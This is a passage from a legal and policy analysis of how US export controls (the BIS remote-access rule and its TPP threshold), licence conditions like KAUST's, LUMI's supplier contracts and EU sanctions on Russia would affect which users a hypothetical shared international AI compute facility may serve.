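BIS will review applications case by case, which is more favorable than the presumption of denial it applies to some chip exports. In January 2026, BIS kept that presumption for chips sent to companies outside China if their headquarters or parent was in Macau or a D:5 country (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese university would therefore face a presumption of denial if it wanted to own B200s in Germany, but case-by-case review if it wanted to use the facility's B200s there.

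The facility would have a decent case for a licence. It could offer records of who used which chips and for how long, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors monitor large training runs anyway. But the US government alone would decide, and BIS can refuse a licence or attach conditions. A user whom the facility has accepted under its own rules would still have to wait for that decision.

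### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

One B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. Under this rule's threshold of 12,000,000, a data centre can therefore give D:5 customers access to up to 333 B200s without a licence. With H100s the limit is 758.

ByteDance's 2,304 chips in Norway total about 82.9 million TPP, almost seven times the threshold. The threshold still applies to the Singapore subsidiary because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Continuing such a lease now requires a licence unless the recommender exception applies.

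The example facility is a closer call. Four of its six approved users have a link to a D:5 country:

| Approved user | Link to a D:5 country | B200 chips | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian start-up | Chinese parent company | 200 | 7.2 million |
| Chinese university | Headquarters in China | 150 | 5.4 million |
| Congolese public health institute | Headquarters in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | 50 | 1.8 million |
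| Russian state research institute | Headquarters in Russia | 50 | 1.8 million |
| **Together** | | **450** | **16.2 million** |

None of the four exceeds the threshold alone, but together they exceed it by 35 percent. The Kenyan university's chips total 14.4 million TPP, more than any of the four, but they don't count toward the threshold because the university has no link to a D:5 country. The company on the Entity List doesn't count either unless its parent is in a D:5 country, though separate rules apply to it.

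The facility would have to take away 117 chips to get back under the threshold. Expelling both the Russian and Congolese institutes would free only 100, but expelling either the Chinese university or the Malaysian start-up would free enough.

The threshold is also small relative to the facility. Its 20,000 chips have a combined TPP of 720 million, so D:5 users could have at most one sixtieth of the total without a licence. China has about a sixth of the world's people, and its government is unlikely to give up its own chips in return for access to part of that sixtieth.

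### Does BIS add the users together?

Whether the example facility needs a licence depends on the answer, and the published descriptions support different answers. BIS's summary of the rule refers to data centres that supply "companies" headquartered in D:5 countries, but its more detailed description of section 744.24 refers to computing power provided to or for "an entity" headquartered there. Morrison Foerster writes "companies", while Wiley writes "an entity".

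Normally nobody would care. Here the two wordings raise two separate issues. "Companies" suggests that universities and public bodies don't count, but also that BIS adds all the customers together. "An entity" includes nearly every kind of organisation, but could mean that BIS compares each one with the threshold separately. This is what happens to the example facility under each combination:

| | Each customer separately | All customers together |
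|---|---|---|
| **Only companies count** | 7.2 million TPP: no licence | 7.2 million TPP: no licence |
| **Any organisation counts** | 7.2 million TPP at most: no licence | 16.2 million TPP: licence |

Only one of the four combinations requires a licence, but a careful lawyer would probably plan for that one.

The threshold is for "aggregate" TPP, which could mean the total for the chips one customer uses or the total across customers. Morrison Foerster describes it as the total for a data centre or a group of linked data centres, and advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing for D:5 customers from the rest. That advice makes most sense if BIS adds customers together. BIS also has a practical reason to do so, because a company could otherwise divide one large lease among several apparently unrelated firms to stay under the threshold.

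The best argument for counting separately is the rule's purpose, since BIS wants to stop advanced models from being trained or run for potential adversaries. A malaria project in Kinshasa and a chemistry project in Shanghai don't amount to an advanced model just because they run at the same facility. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the aggregation method among the main issues industry should comment on, so the final rule may be clearer.

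### Do universities, ministries and international organisations count?

The licence requirement probably covers universities and ministries as well as companies, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes it using the wider word "entity". BIS used the same word in an older headquarters rule, regulation 744.23, which gives a Chinese cloud provider as an example but doesn't limit the rule to businesses. A narrower reading would also subject a Chinese start-up to more scrutiny than a Chinese military university, which would be strange. And the EAR's general definition of a "person" includes governments, their agencies and non-profit organisations.

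The headquarters test gives some odd results for academic users. A Chinese doctoral student at a university in Munich wouldn't count, because the university is headquartered in Germany, but a German professor visiting Shanghai for a year probably would if they logged in through the Chinese host university's account.

Joint projects are harder to assess because BIS covers indirect access, and computing provided "for" a D:5 customer as well as "to" one. Suppose the Kenyan university uses all 400 of its chips to train a crop-disease model with a university in Beijing, which will own half the results. If BIS treats the whole project as computing for the Chinese partner, the project counts as 14.4 million TPP and exceeds the threshold on its own. It is unclear how large the partner's role must be for BIS to treat the project this way. A shared facility would need an answer quickly, because it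 exists partly to encourage such projects.

International organisations also have headquarters. The World Health Organization's is in Geneva, so its staff in Kinshasa shouldn't count as Congolese users. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank's is in Beijing, so on a literal reading the bank would count as a Chinese user, although many US allies are members.

The facility itself could also need a licence, because BIS puts the duty to get one on the owner or operator of the data centre, or on whoever else makes the transfer. BIS's summary has no exemption for treaty bodies, though a treaty body that ignored the duty might still be immune from action by US courts or agencies.

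### Does shared time count at its peak or on average?

A commercial customer like ByteDance may lease the same chips day and night for a year, which makes its computing power easy to calculate. But scientific users generally queue a job, use hundreds of chips for a few hours and then use none for a week.

TPP measures how fast chips can compute, not how much computing a user has done. If the Chinese university traded its 150 permanent chips for 600 chips for six hours a day, it would get the same amount of computing. Its average would still be 5.4 million TPP, but its peak would be 21.6 million, well above the threshold.

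The descriptions by BIS and the two law firms do not specify whether the limit applies to a user's peak or average speed. Peak speed is the more natural reading, since a limit on access that "exceeds" a given speed suggests that exceeding it briefly is enough. An average would also require a set period, and if BIS averaged over a year, a user could run well above the limit for a month and still average below it.

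If peak use is what counts, the facility could perhaps comply by setting its scheduling software so that users with D:5 links never hold more than 333 B200s between them at once. Running continuously, those chips would still provide 74 percent of the computing that the four were promised. The Congolese institute's share would fall from 50 chips to about 37, which would be inconvenient but might not ruin its work.

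The scheduler decides where each job runs, so D:5 users could end up on any of the 20,000 chips. A nervous supplier might object that this gives them access to all 20,000, though that seems to stretch the word "access". To be safe, the facility could set aside 333 particular chips for D:5 users and let them run only on those, but some of those chips would sit idle whenever demand is low.

### The poor countries on the list

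News coverage of the rule is mostly about China, but D:5 has more than twenty members. Russia, Iran and North Korea are there, as one would expect. So are many of the countries that a facility with a development mission would most want to serve. Nine D:5 countries are also on the United Nations list of 44 least developed countries:

- Afghanistan
- the Central African Republic
- the Democratic Republic of the Congo
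- Eritrea
- Haiti
- Myanmar
- Somalia
- South Sudan
- Sudan

Zimbabwe, Nicaragua, Lebanon and Syria are poor or fairly poor D:5 countries that are not on the UN list. The Democratic Republic of the Congo alone has more than 100 million people.

The State Department decides which countries are under a US arms embargo, and its list prevails if it differs from the one printed in the EAR. A country's status can therefore change without a new chip rule. The department lifted its embargo on Cambodia, a least developed country, in November 2025. It restricted arms exports to Ethiopia in 2021, so an Ethiopian university should check whether Ethiopia is on the list.

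The US put most of the poor countries on this list because of civil wars, coups or human rights abuses, before AI chips were a concern. The list is therefore a poor guide to who might train a dangerous AI model, though an arms embargo makes sense for keeping rifles out of a civil war. The Congolese health institute, for example, could not train such a model with 50 B200s.

The institute would be safe if the threshold applied to each user separately. If BIS adds the users together, the institute competes with Chinese users for the same 333 chips. If the facility had already given Chinese users all 333, giving the institute even one would take the facility over the threshold. The facility would have to reserve part of the allowance for small D:5 countries, or the largest would probably use all of it.

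### The case for and against the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security argues in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that companies should not be able to get around limits on chip exports by renting the same chips in a third country. This is hard to dispute if one accepts the limits, because a B200 chip does the same arithmetic for ByteDance in Glomfjord as it would in Beijing. The preamble mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, algorithm theft and disinformation as things a rival could pursue with rented computing.

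A good argument against the rule is that an operator can monitor a rented chip and switch it off, but can do neither once it has sold the chip. Scher and colleagues rely on this in their proposal for a compute cap, which lets outsiders rent chips inside member states. If the rule drives Chinese users away from foreign data centres, some will move to Chinese chips or smuggled Nvidia ones, where no outsider can see what they are training. It is uncertain how many will, and the US government may reasonably prefer that they have less computing power, even if it can see less of how they use it.

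The threshold also fits poorly with a treaty cap. Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues use, 333 B200s would reach their proposed treaty limit of 10^24 operations in about 15 days, yet the US rule would not require a licence for that run. D:5 users sharing a thousand B200s for small, monitored projects would need a US licence, even though they would not approach the treaty limit. A facility that enforced the cap would already prevent the largest training runs, so the remaining US concerns would mostly be about running models and about smaller models with military uses. Those concerns are real, but limiting the number of chips is a crude way to address them.

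The lawyers mainly object to how the rule treats past conduct. Morrison Foerster says it makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave D:5 companies remote access. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones, but it would hardly have needed a new control if the existing ones already covered remote access, and if they didn't, what operators like Nscale did was lawful. The 2009 and 2014 opinions give those operators a strong argument that they relied on the government's own reading. The dispute could affect the facility if it takes over an older data centre, because buying or using a chip with knowledge of a past violation can itself violate the EAR.

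Suing over the rule would be difficult. Challenges to a US agency's rules usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its powers, exempts BIS's export controls from most of that law. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Public comments and direct lobbying are probably more promising.

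The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. A facility that wanted an exemption would therefore need the agreement of more than the Commerce Department.

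### What has happened since

The rule has been in force for only about two weeks, so there is little evidence of its effects. Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that Asian data centres were offering US customers computing power originally meant for Chinese ones. The source, who declined to name the buyers or sellers, is the chief executive of Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing capacity.

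The hourly rent for a B300, Nvidia's successor to the B200, fell 7 percent from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to Liquid Compute's index. That was still well above the $4.55 of a year earlier, and part of the fall may have come before BIS announced the rule. On Shenzhen's grey market, a B300 server cost up to $3.4 million. If these prices last, the rule has made computing slightly cheaper for customers the United States does not object to and has left many Chinese buyers still looking for chips.

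Malaysia reacted quickly, telling 117 approved data-centre projects to comply, according to the *Financial Times* report that Stan cites. This suggests that a host state may help enforce a US rule inside its own borders before any US official has to. The remote-access control applies worldwide, so a facility in Germany or Norway is not exempt because of its location. Stan describes the control as covering data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but those are the five countries with a new licence requirement for deliveries.

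Nscale still seems to be pursuing Chinese customers. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reported deals at various stages with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies. The Tencent deal would involve about 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. Even if each chip were only as powerful as a B200, the total would be 18 times the threshold. The deals face review under the new rules, and the outcome will be the first good evidence of what "case by case" means. If BIS approves a lease of that size for Tencent, it will find it hard to justify refusing 450 chips for the facility's four users.

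### Congress may go further

The November rule controls computing services by controlling chips, because current law gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. The Remote Access Security Act would also give BIS power over remote access. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate didn't take it up. The House passed a new version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The bill does not appear to have become law.

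The Act would matter most for chips that the facility already has. Today BIS needs a new delivery or a change of use before it can demand a licence. With the Act, it could regulate the log-in directly, even for a user who had run the same project on the same chips for years. It could also set a threshold much lower than 12 million TPP without having to show that giving a researcher a password counts as transferring a chip. BIS would still have to write the rules before anyone was banned from the facility, but the Act would remove the best legal argument against those rules, which is that Congress gave BIS power over the movement of goods and technology, and an approved user who logs in from Kinshasa has moved neither.

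## How else do US rules reach the facility's users?

US rules can also reach the facility's users through lists of named people and organisations, the Americans on its staff, the conditions of an export licence and its suppliers' contracts. Licence conditions and contracts probably matter most, because they can restrict who logs in even where US export law doesn't regulate the log-in. Supercomputing centres in Saudi Arabia and Finland already have access rules of this kind.

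### Named users and forbidden purposes

The Entity List names foreign companies, universities and government bodies that US agencies consider a risk to national security or foreign policy. Its licence requirement applies to items, not to services such as rented computing power. So the Entity List alone probably doesn't stop a listed company that only logs in to the facility.

The facility would still have to be careful about how it buys chips, because the restriction applies if the listed company is the buyer, the recipient or the end user. If the facility orders 100 B200s for the company and Nvidia knows this, Nvidia has good reason to treat the company as the end user and refuse to ship without a licence. If the facility buys chips for a common pool, where the company queues like every other user, the facility looks more like the end user. Downloads are a separate risk, since software can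 also be a controlled item.

Export law also restricts certain uses, whoever the user is. CustomsMobile's *Part 744—Control Policy* lists sections on nuclear uses, rockets, drones, and chemical and biological weapons. Other sections cover military and military-intelligence uses in particular countries. These sections are also mainly about items, but BIS has extended them to some computing services. According to BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), an in-country transfer can occur when a data centre starts using chips it already owns to train AI models for a customer headquartered in a D:5 country. The chips stay where they are, but BIS treats the new work as a change of end use or end user.

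It is unclear when such a transfer needs a licence. The statement's introduction refers to knowledge that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but the examples after it mention only training for a D:5 customer. If the examples also require that knowledge, then under this guidance a Chinese university could train an ordinary chemistry model at the facility without a licence. Otherwise, any training for that university might need one. The first reading is more plausible, because under the second the November 2026 rule would have added little.

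The statement is also only guidance. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded* that the May 2025 documents are not official rules, though they show that BIS will scrutinise advanced-chip transactions everywhere, including those between non-Americans.

US Treasury sanctions go further because they cover services directly. When the Treasury blocks a person, Americans and US companies generally may not provide that person with funds, goods or services, and computing time is a service. This can affect a European treaty body if its bank or cloud contractor is a US company, even though the body itself is not American. Foreigners can also violate sanctions by causing an American to violate them. In 2017, for example, the Singaporean company CSE TransTel paid about $12 million to settle allegations that it had sent dollar payments for Iranian projects through US banks. Under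 many programmes, the Treasury can also sanction foreigners who give a blocked person significant help, even if no American is involved.

| Rule | What it mainly restricts | Does it cover a user who only logs in? |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Sending controlled items to a listed body | Probably not |
| Weapons and military purposes | Sending items, or changing their use, for a forbidden purpose | Sometimes, according to BIS's 2025 guidance on AI training |
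| Treasury blocking sanctions | Almost any dealing between an American and a blocked person | Yes, if an American is involved |

The Treasury's list can restrict items too. According to BIS's *Part 744 Control Policy*, section 744.8 of the EAR requires exporters to get authorisation if a party to the transaction is a person the Treasury has blocked under certain programmes.

#### Checking who owns a user

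Treasury sanctions extend to any company at least 50 percent owned by blocked persons. The law firm Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* explains that BIS's lists have historically not used this ownership test. BIS's own 50 percent rule is suspended, and until the suspension ends, the Entity List covers a listed company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025).

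BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. That is awkwardly short for a facility that plans its users' access by the year. The facility would be wise to ask for ownership records now, because otherwise it may have to check hundreds of companies in January.

#### Could BIS list the facility itself?

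BIS warns in its guidance that it can add foreign parties, including data centres, to the Entity List for acting against US security interests, even if they haven't violated the EAR. One example is training models that could support military intelligence in a D:5 country.

Being listed would be much worse for the facility than losing one user, because every delivery of controlled chips or parts to it would then need a licence. A committee of US agencies adds names to the list by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. Listing a treaty body that US allies had joined would strain US relations with them, and BIS might never do it. But an operator worried about the threat may still turn away lawful users as a precaution.

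### What may the Americans on the staff do?

The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration* notes that the EAR mostly cover goods, software and technology rather than services. Section 744.6 is an exception that limits what "U.S. persons" may do anywhere in the world. The term covers US citizens, permanent residents, US companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) confirms that the section applies even to work that involves no items subject to the EAR. A facility with only Chinese chips would therefore still have to consider whether the section restricts its American engineers' work.

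The current rule is *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* in the eCFR, the US government's online collection of regulations. Without a BIS licence, Americans may not support nuclear weapons or missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons in any country. They also need a licence to support military intelligence in Belarus, Myanmar, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or the few countries under the strictest US embargoes. By default, BIS refuses licences for military intelligence.

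"Support" includes any contract, service or job that the American knows may assist one of these purposes. Suppose an American at the facility maintains the scheduling software and learns that a user is analysing satellite images for a Chinese military-intelligence agency. Fixing a bug in that user's computing job would clearly be support. Keeping the scheduler running for all users could be support too, because it also benefits the agency. The facility could ask its American staff not to work on the project, but they can't easily stop maintaining the scheduler. Expelling the user would be simpler, and the facility's own rules would probably forbid the image analysis anyway.

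BIS's 2025 guidance applies the same idea to AI. It says an American may need a licence for work that could assist AI training for a party headquartered in a D:5 country, and it's again unclear whether the model must have a weapons or intelligence purpose. But the guidance can't add countries to the regulation. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is in D:5 but isn't on the list of countries for military intelligence, so an American who helps the Congolese health institute train a malaria model might need a licence only if the project were connected to weapons.

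Individuals can go to prison for wilful violations, so they and their employers tend to be careful. In October 2022 BIS restricted Americans' work for advanced chip plants in China. ASML, the Dutch lithography company, told its US employees to stop serving all customers in China while it worked out which plants were affected. BIS has since exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain partner countries. The exemption covers only the chip-making rules, so an American at a facility in Germany could not rely on it for work that supports weapons or military intelligence.

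The limits could become broader. In July 2024 BIS proposed extending them to ordinary military users, but the text in force in August 2026 still covered only military intelligence. BIS can also tell a particular American, orally at first, that an activity needs a licence because it could involve forbidden support. It could give such a notice to the facility's head of operations without contacting the facility.

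#### When is showing someone a document an export?

BIS treats showing a foreigner controlled technology or source code in the United States as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. Showing it abroad to someone from a third country is a deemed reexport. If a Chinese engineer reads controlled, unpublished Nvidia design documents at the facility's office in Germany, the documents count as reexported to China under the EAR. BIS goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in China who has since become a German citizen counts as German.

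A deemed reexport doesn't always need a licence. In 2023, BIS exempted deemed reexports from its main licence requirement for advanced-chip technology, though it could end the exemption. Published information and the results of fundamental research are outside the EAR.

These rules affect the facility's staff more than its users. A researcher who submits a job and downloads the results normally sees no chip designs, and letting someone run a compiled program doesn't count as releasing its source code. The facility might have to keep some engineers out of some technical meetings because of their nationality. That would be unpleasant in an international organisation, but it wouldn't stop anyone from using the chips.

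### What BIS required of a Saudi university

BIS can attach almost any condition to an export licence, including conditions on services that it couldn't regulate directly. A buyer who wants the machine has to accept these conditions. The best-documented example is the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), a research university in Saudi Arabia that runs a series of supercomputers called Shaheen.

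KAUST's controls are older than the current dispute over AI chips. The version history in its March 2024 terms of use (KAUST, 2024) goes back to 2009. It records an update to a list of "tier 4 countries" in January 2021, nearly two years before the first big US controls on AI chips. KAUST added a check on organisations in November 2022.

The rules became more detailed in October 2024, in KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024). These cover the Shaheen III section that runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) and a smaller cluster called Ibex. An outside user has to get past several restrictions:

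- **Country.** KAUST may admit organisations and nationals from "Tier 1" and "Tier 3" countries, subject to the export licence and other rules. It lists Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria separately.
- **Name.** KAUST checks users and their organisations against the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines the Entity List, the Treasury's list and several others. It can make exceptions only for those on the Unverified List, which covers parties whose reliability BIS has been unable to confirm.
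- **Subject.** Shaheen III's CPU section is only for education and research in listed fields, such as desalination, crops, geosciences and health. Ibex users may study anything that the university's policies and export rules allow.
- **Purpose.** KAUST bans military, intelligence and weapons work on both systems.

KAUST may also admit other institutions that the US government has specifically approved in the export licence, so the US government effectively shares the decision to admit them.

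The country tiers come from an old US rule on computer exports and do not match the arms embargo list, D:5. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia and Haiti are in D:5 but also in Tier 1, with Germany and Japan. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia itself are in Tier 3. A Chinese university's country alone therefore did not bar it from the CPU section, though it could fail another check.

The permitted subjects can change quickly. In March 2024 the list included solar energy, Red Sea ecology and computational genomics, but not health. By October KAUST had added health, microbiology, data science and industrial development. KAUST lists these subjects under export compliance, so the change probably reflects a new or amended licence. An approved malaria project could have been barred in spring but permitted by autumn, for reasons unrelated to its risks.

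#### The AI chips

Shaheen III's GPU section, which contains its AI chips, came later. In September 2023, *HPC AI Activities at KAUST and the Middle East* (Lee, 2023) listed it as planned for 2024. According to *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* (KAUST, 2025), KAUST took ownership of it from the manufacturer, HPE, in October 2025, "in full compliance with the export license conditions" imposed by BIS. KAUST scheduled activation for early 2026. Licensing may have caused some of the delay, but so may late hardware or ordinary installation problems.

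The section has 2,800 Nvidia GH200s, each containing an H100-class chip. Their combined TPP is about 44 million, equal to that of 1,230 B200s, so the example facility would be about 16 times as powerful as the section.

KAUST has a separate access policy for these chips, which restricts access while a user is travelling in a D:5 country, according to its user guide, *Shaheen III GPU*. A professor with every necessary approval could therefore lose access during a conference in Beijing. This policy is much harsher than the CPU rules, under which organisations from several D:5 countries were in the most favoured tier. At a facility whose users log in from where they live, a travel rule like this would in effect ban users in D:5 countries, whatever their nationality.

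#### What compliance costs

All this takes staff and paperwork. An outside organisation's researchers can apply only with a signed letter from one of its managers because, according to KAUST's application form (2025), the laboratory must "strictly control access". Project teams using the CPU section report at least every three months on everything they have run. KAUST has advertised through NACUA, an association of US university lawyers, for an export control officer whose duties include control plans for the supercomputing laboratory. Even a researcher who wants one controlled GPU for a desktop computer has to send a form to a review team under KAUST's *GPU/Export-Controlled Component Procurement Procedure*.

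The university also seems to have changed its attitude to Chinese partners. One of its professors, Jinchao Xu, launched an Arabic language model called AceGPT with two institutions in Shenzhen. OODA Loop's *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips* reported that people at KAUST feared the university could lose its access to US chips because of such ties. The university's new president, Edward Byrne, then signalled that KAUST would cut ties with China if they endangered its chip supply, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*. His statement doesn't show that KAUST ended any project, but it suggests that a buyer that depends on future licences may give up more than its current licence requires.

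#### Would the facility face the same conditions?

US rules can also reach the facility's users through licence conditions, if the facility needs a licence. BIS can attach conditions to the sale of B200s to Saudi Arabia because every such sale needs its permission. A treaty body's facility in Germany would need a licence only if it gave D:5 users more than 12 million TPP.

A facility that needed US approval would find it hard to know what conditions to expect. The US Commerce Department has approved chips for G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both companies meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urges the department to publish these requirements.

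BIS's January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China requires lists of remote users, whom the old cloud-computing opinions left outside the EAR. If BIS set a similar condition for a treaty facility, the facility would have to give the United States the names of researchers from other states. Some members might object to that more than to the occasional refusal of a user.

### How a Finnish supercomputer agreed to US rules

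Contracts can have a similar effect without any licence. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, is probably the closest existing match for the proposed facility, since several states share it, it is in the EU and it uses US technology. CSC, a Finnish public company, runs it for a group of European countries and the EU's supercomputing body.

Under LUMI's export rules of February 2026, users must not breach US export restrictions or sanctions when using the service (LUMI, 2026). LUMI explains that its agreements with American vendors and its other suppliers contain these restrictions, "and in that way they bind LUMI". It promised its suppliers that it would respect US rules, and it requires the same promise from its users. It doesn't claim that US law applies directly to a Finnish computing centre or to its users.

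A contract with a US vendor can extend US rules to people they would not otherwise bind. For example, the United States has a broad embargo on Cuba, but the EU does not. A Finnish centre that let a Cuban biologist use its computer might not break EU sanctions, but it could still break its contract with a US vendor. The vendor could then stop maintaining the machine or sue for damages without any action by US officials.

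Some of LUMI's conditions are also broader than US law requires. Users must confirm that they have no affiliation with organisations operating in countries subject to sanctions. Read literally, this could exclude an employee of the World Health Organization, which works in many such countries. Users must also promise not to use LUMI in those countries or transfer results and "competences" to countries under export restrictions. A researcher who took a malaria model home to Kinshasa might break one of these promises, depending on which countries the conditions cover. LUMI presumably applies them with some common sense, but a cautious administrator could refuse a user because of the wording alone.

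LUMI's separate terms of use (2026) include a warning that hardware and software makers may limit use by nationality or affiliation. LUMI can suspend an account without notice if it has a justified reason to suspect a breach of the terms. Disputes fall under Finnish law and go to a Helsinki court, so a user could in principle sue there. But the case would be hard to win because the user has accepted the US restrictions as part of the contract.

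A treaty facility would have more bargaining power than most supercomputing centres because it would be buying 20,000 B200s at once. It could ask Nvidia for a narrower clause that covered only the laws that bind Nvidia. Nvidia's lawyers would probably resist any term that required the company to keep supplying parts after a US official had told it to stop. They might accept letting the facility decide whether to serve a Cuban user, as long as no American or US company helps serve that user.

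### What happens to the six users?

The table assumes that nobody is working on weapons or military intelligence. The last two columns show what would happen if the facility had conditions like KAUST's or contracts like LUMI's.

| Approved user | US lists | American staff | Licence conditions like KAUST's | Contracts like LUMI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan university | No problem | May help | Admitted, within permitted fields | Admitted |
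| Congolese health institute | No problem | May help | Admitted to CPUs, restricted on AI chips | In doubt because of its country |
| Malaysian start-up | Depends on its parent | May help, with checks on who gets the model | Depends on its parent and its field | Probably admitted |
| Chinese university | No problem unless listed | May be wary of AI training | Possible on CPUs, restricted on AI chips | In doubt |
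| Russian state institute | Depends on Treasury sanctions | Likely to refuse | Possible on CPUs, restricted on AI chips | Almost certainly excluded |
| Company on the Entity List | Cannot receive controlled items without a licence | May be wary | Excluded by name | Probably excluded |

The Entity List probably wouldn't stop the listed company from using 100 chips in a shared pool. But a screening condition like KAUST's would, and so would a supplier that insisted on one, even if the facility had a sound legal argument for serving the company.

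How US rules apply to the Malaysian start-up depends on its Chinese parent. If the Treasury has blocked the parent and the parent owns at least half of the start-up, the start-up is already under the same sanctions. If the parent is only on the Entity List, that restriction doesn't apply to the start-up until at least 10 January 2027. BIS's 2025 guidance on AI training refers to customers headquartered in D:5 countries, so it doesn't obviously cover the start-up when it trains a model for itself. The guidance would cover the start-up if it trained the model for its parent in China and the other conditions were met.

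The United States hasn't blocked every Russian state body, so the facility would have to check whether it has blocked the Russian institute or its owners. But an American engineer or bank is unlikely to spend much time checking this for the sake of 50 chips. The EU's sanctions raise a separate problem under the host state's own law.

The Congolese institute would do best at a facility that needs no US licence and has negotiated narrow contracts. Neither the US lists nor the limits on American staff block its malaria research. It would lose access only if the facility, its suppliers or BIS adopted a rule covering whole countries, as KAUST did for travel.

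The other users could affect even the Kenyan university. If the four users with D:5 links took the facility over 12 million TPP, BIS could attach KAUST-style conditions to the licence for the next delivery, and these could apply to everyone who uses the new chips. The Kenyan researchers might then have to keep to a list of permitted subjects, report on their work every few months and let the facility give their names to the US government.

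## Which users must the host state itself exclude?

A facility in the EU would have to exclude the Russian state research institute even if the United States had no export controls. Since 25 November 2025, EU sanctions have banned providing high-performance computing to the Russian government or any organisation established in Russia. EU law doesn't automatically exclude the other five users, as long as their work is civilian and they aren't on an EU sanctions list. But European computing centres differ widely in how they apply the law, and one would exclude even the Kenyan university.

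### The EU ban on computing for Russia

The ban is in Article 5n of Regulation 833/2014, which contains most of the EU's trade sanctions on Russia. In June 2022, the article first banned services such as accounting and management consulting. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments vote, added computing in October 2025 in its 19th package of Russia sanctions. According to the European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025), the aim was to block Russian access to advanced digital capabilities within the EU.

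In the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014 concerning restrictive measures* (2025), point (g) covers access to AI models and to "platforms for their training, fine-tuning and inference". Point (h) covers "high-performance computing, including access to graphic processing unit-accelerated computing", and quantum computing. Nearly everything the facility does would fall under (h), and training or running a model would also fall under (g).

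Unlike the US remote-access rule, the EU ban has no minimum amount of compute. Under the European Commission's January 2026 guidance, *Provision of Services* (2026), the ban covers renting out a single GPU-powered virtual machine as well as selling time on a supercomputer. Giving the time away probably wouldn't avoid the ban, because the Commission treats free legal advice the same as paid advice under the same article.

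The ban also covers technical assistance related to the computing, so an engineer who debugs the institute's code from a help desk would break it. An EU provider needs advance permission to provide the Russian government with services that Article 5n doesn't ban, such as a training course. Ashurst's *Overview of the EU's 19th sanction package* confirms that the permission requirement applies to any service, direct or indirect.

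#### Who counts as Russian?

The EU test differs from the American one, which depends on where a user or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Under the European Commission's guidance, a subsidiary incorporated outside Russia isn't "established in Russia", even if a Russian company owns all of it. The facility may serve that subsidiary unless the computing would actually benefit the Russian parent. A Russian company's foreign branch counts as Russian if it has no legal personality of its own.

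The ban does not cover private individuals. A Russian doctoral student at a university in Munich could use the facility, and this article would also allow a hobbyist in Moscow to use it. But a scientist who logs in under their own name to run the institute's simulations is indirectly providing the institute with a banned service, and EU law separately forbids knowingly taking part in schemes to get around the sanctions.

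EU nationals must obey the ban anywhere in the world. If the facility moved to Nairobi, its German and Finnish engineers still couldn't help the Russian institute. The ban resembles the US limits on what Americans may do abroad, except that it covers ordinary computing and not only weapons or military intelligence.

#### Could the institute get permission?

Possibly, but only for certain kinds of work. A national authority may authorise computing for Russia if it is necessary for one of a list of purposes, including:

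- humanitarian aid
- civil society work that directly promotes democracy, human rights or the rule of law in Russia
- keeping infrastructure running that is critical for health, safety or the environment
- civil nuclear safety and nuclear research cooperation
- contributions by Russian nationals to international open-source projects, if the computing is strictly necessary for them.

Ordinary science isn't on the list of grounds for an authorisation, so an institute that studies galaxies would have no case, though one that models reactor accidents would have a decent one. Health research is also hard to fit under them. Article 5n's automatic exemption for public health emergencies and natural disasters covers engineering, satellite services and some software, but not computing. If a new disease broke out in Siberia, a Russian institute would have to apply for a humanitarian authorisation before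 it could model the spread on the facility's chips.

The Council also let authorities authorise services for "intergovernmental cooperation in space programmes", but only satellite services. A similar clause for computing would be useful to a treaty computing facility, and the Council probably didn't include one simply because nobody had such a facility in mind.

The European Commission notes that authorities must decide on authorisations case by case and can't approve a whole category of transactions, though one decision may cover a series of similar services to the same Russian client. Each authorisation is valid in only one member state, so a facility with sites in Germany and Finland would need two.

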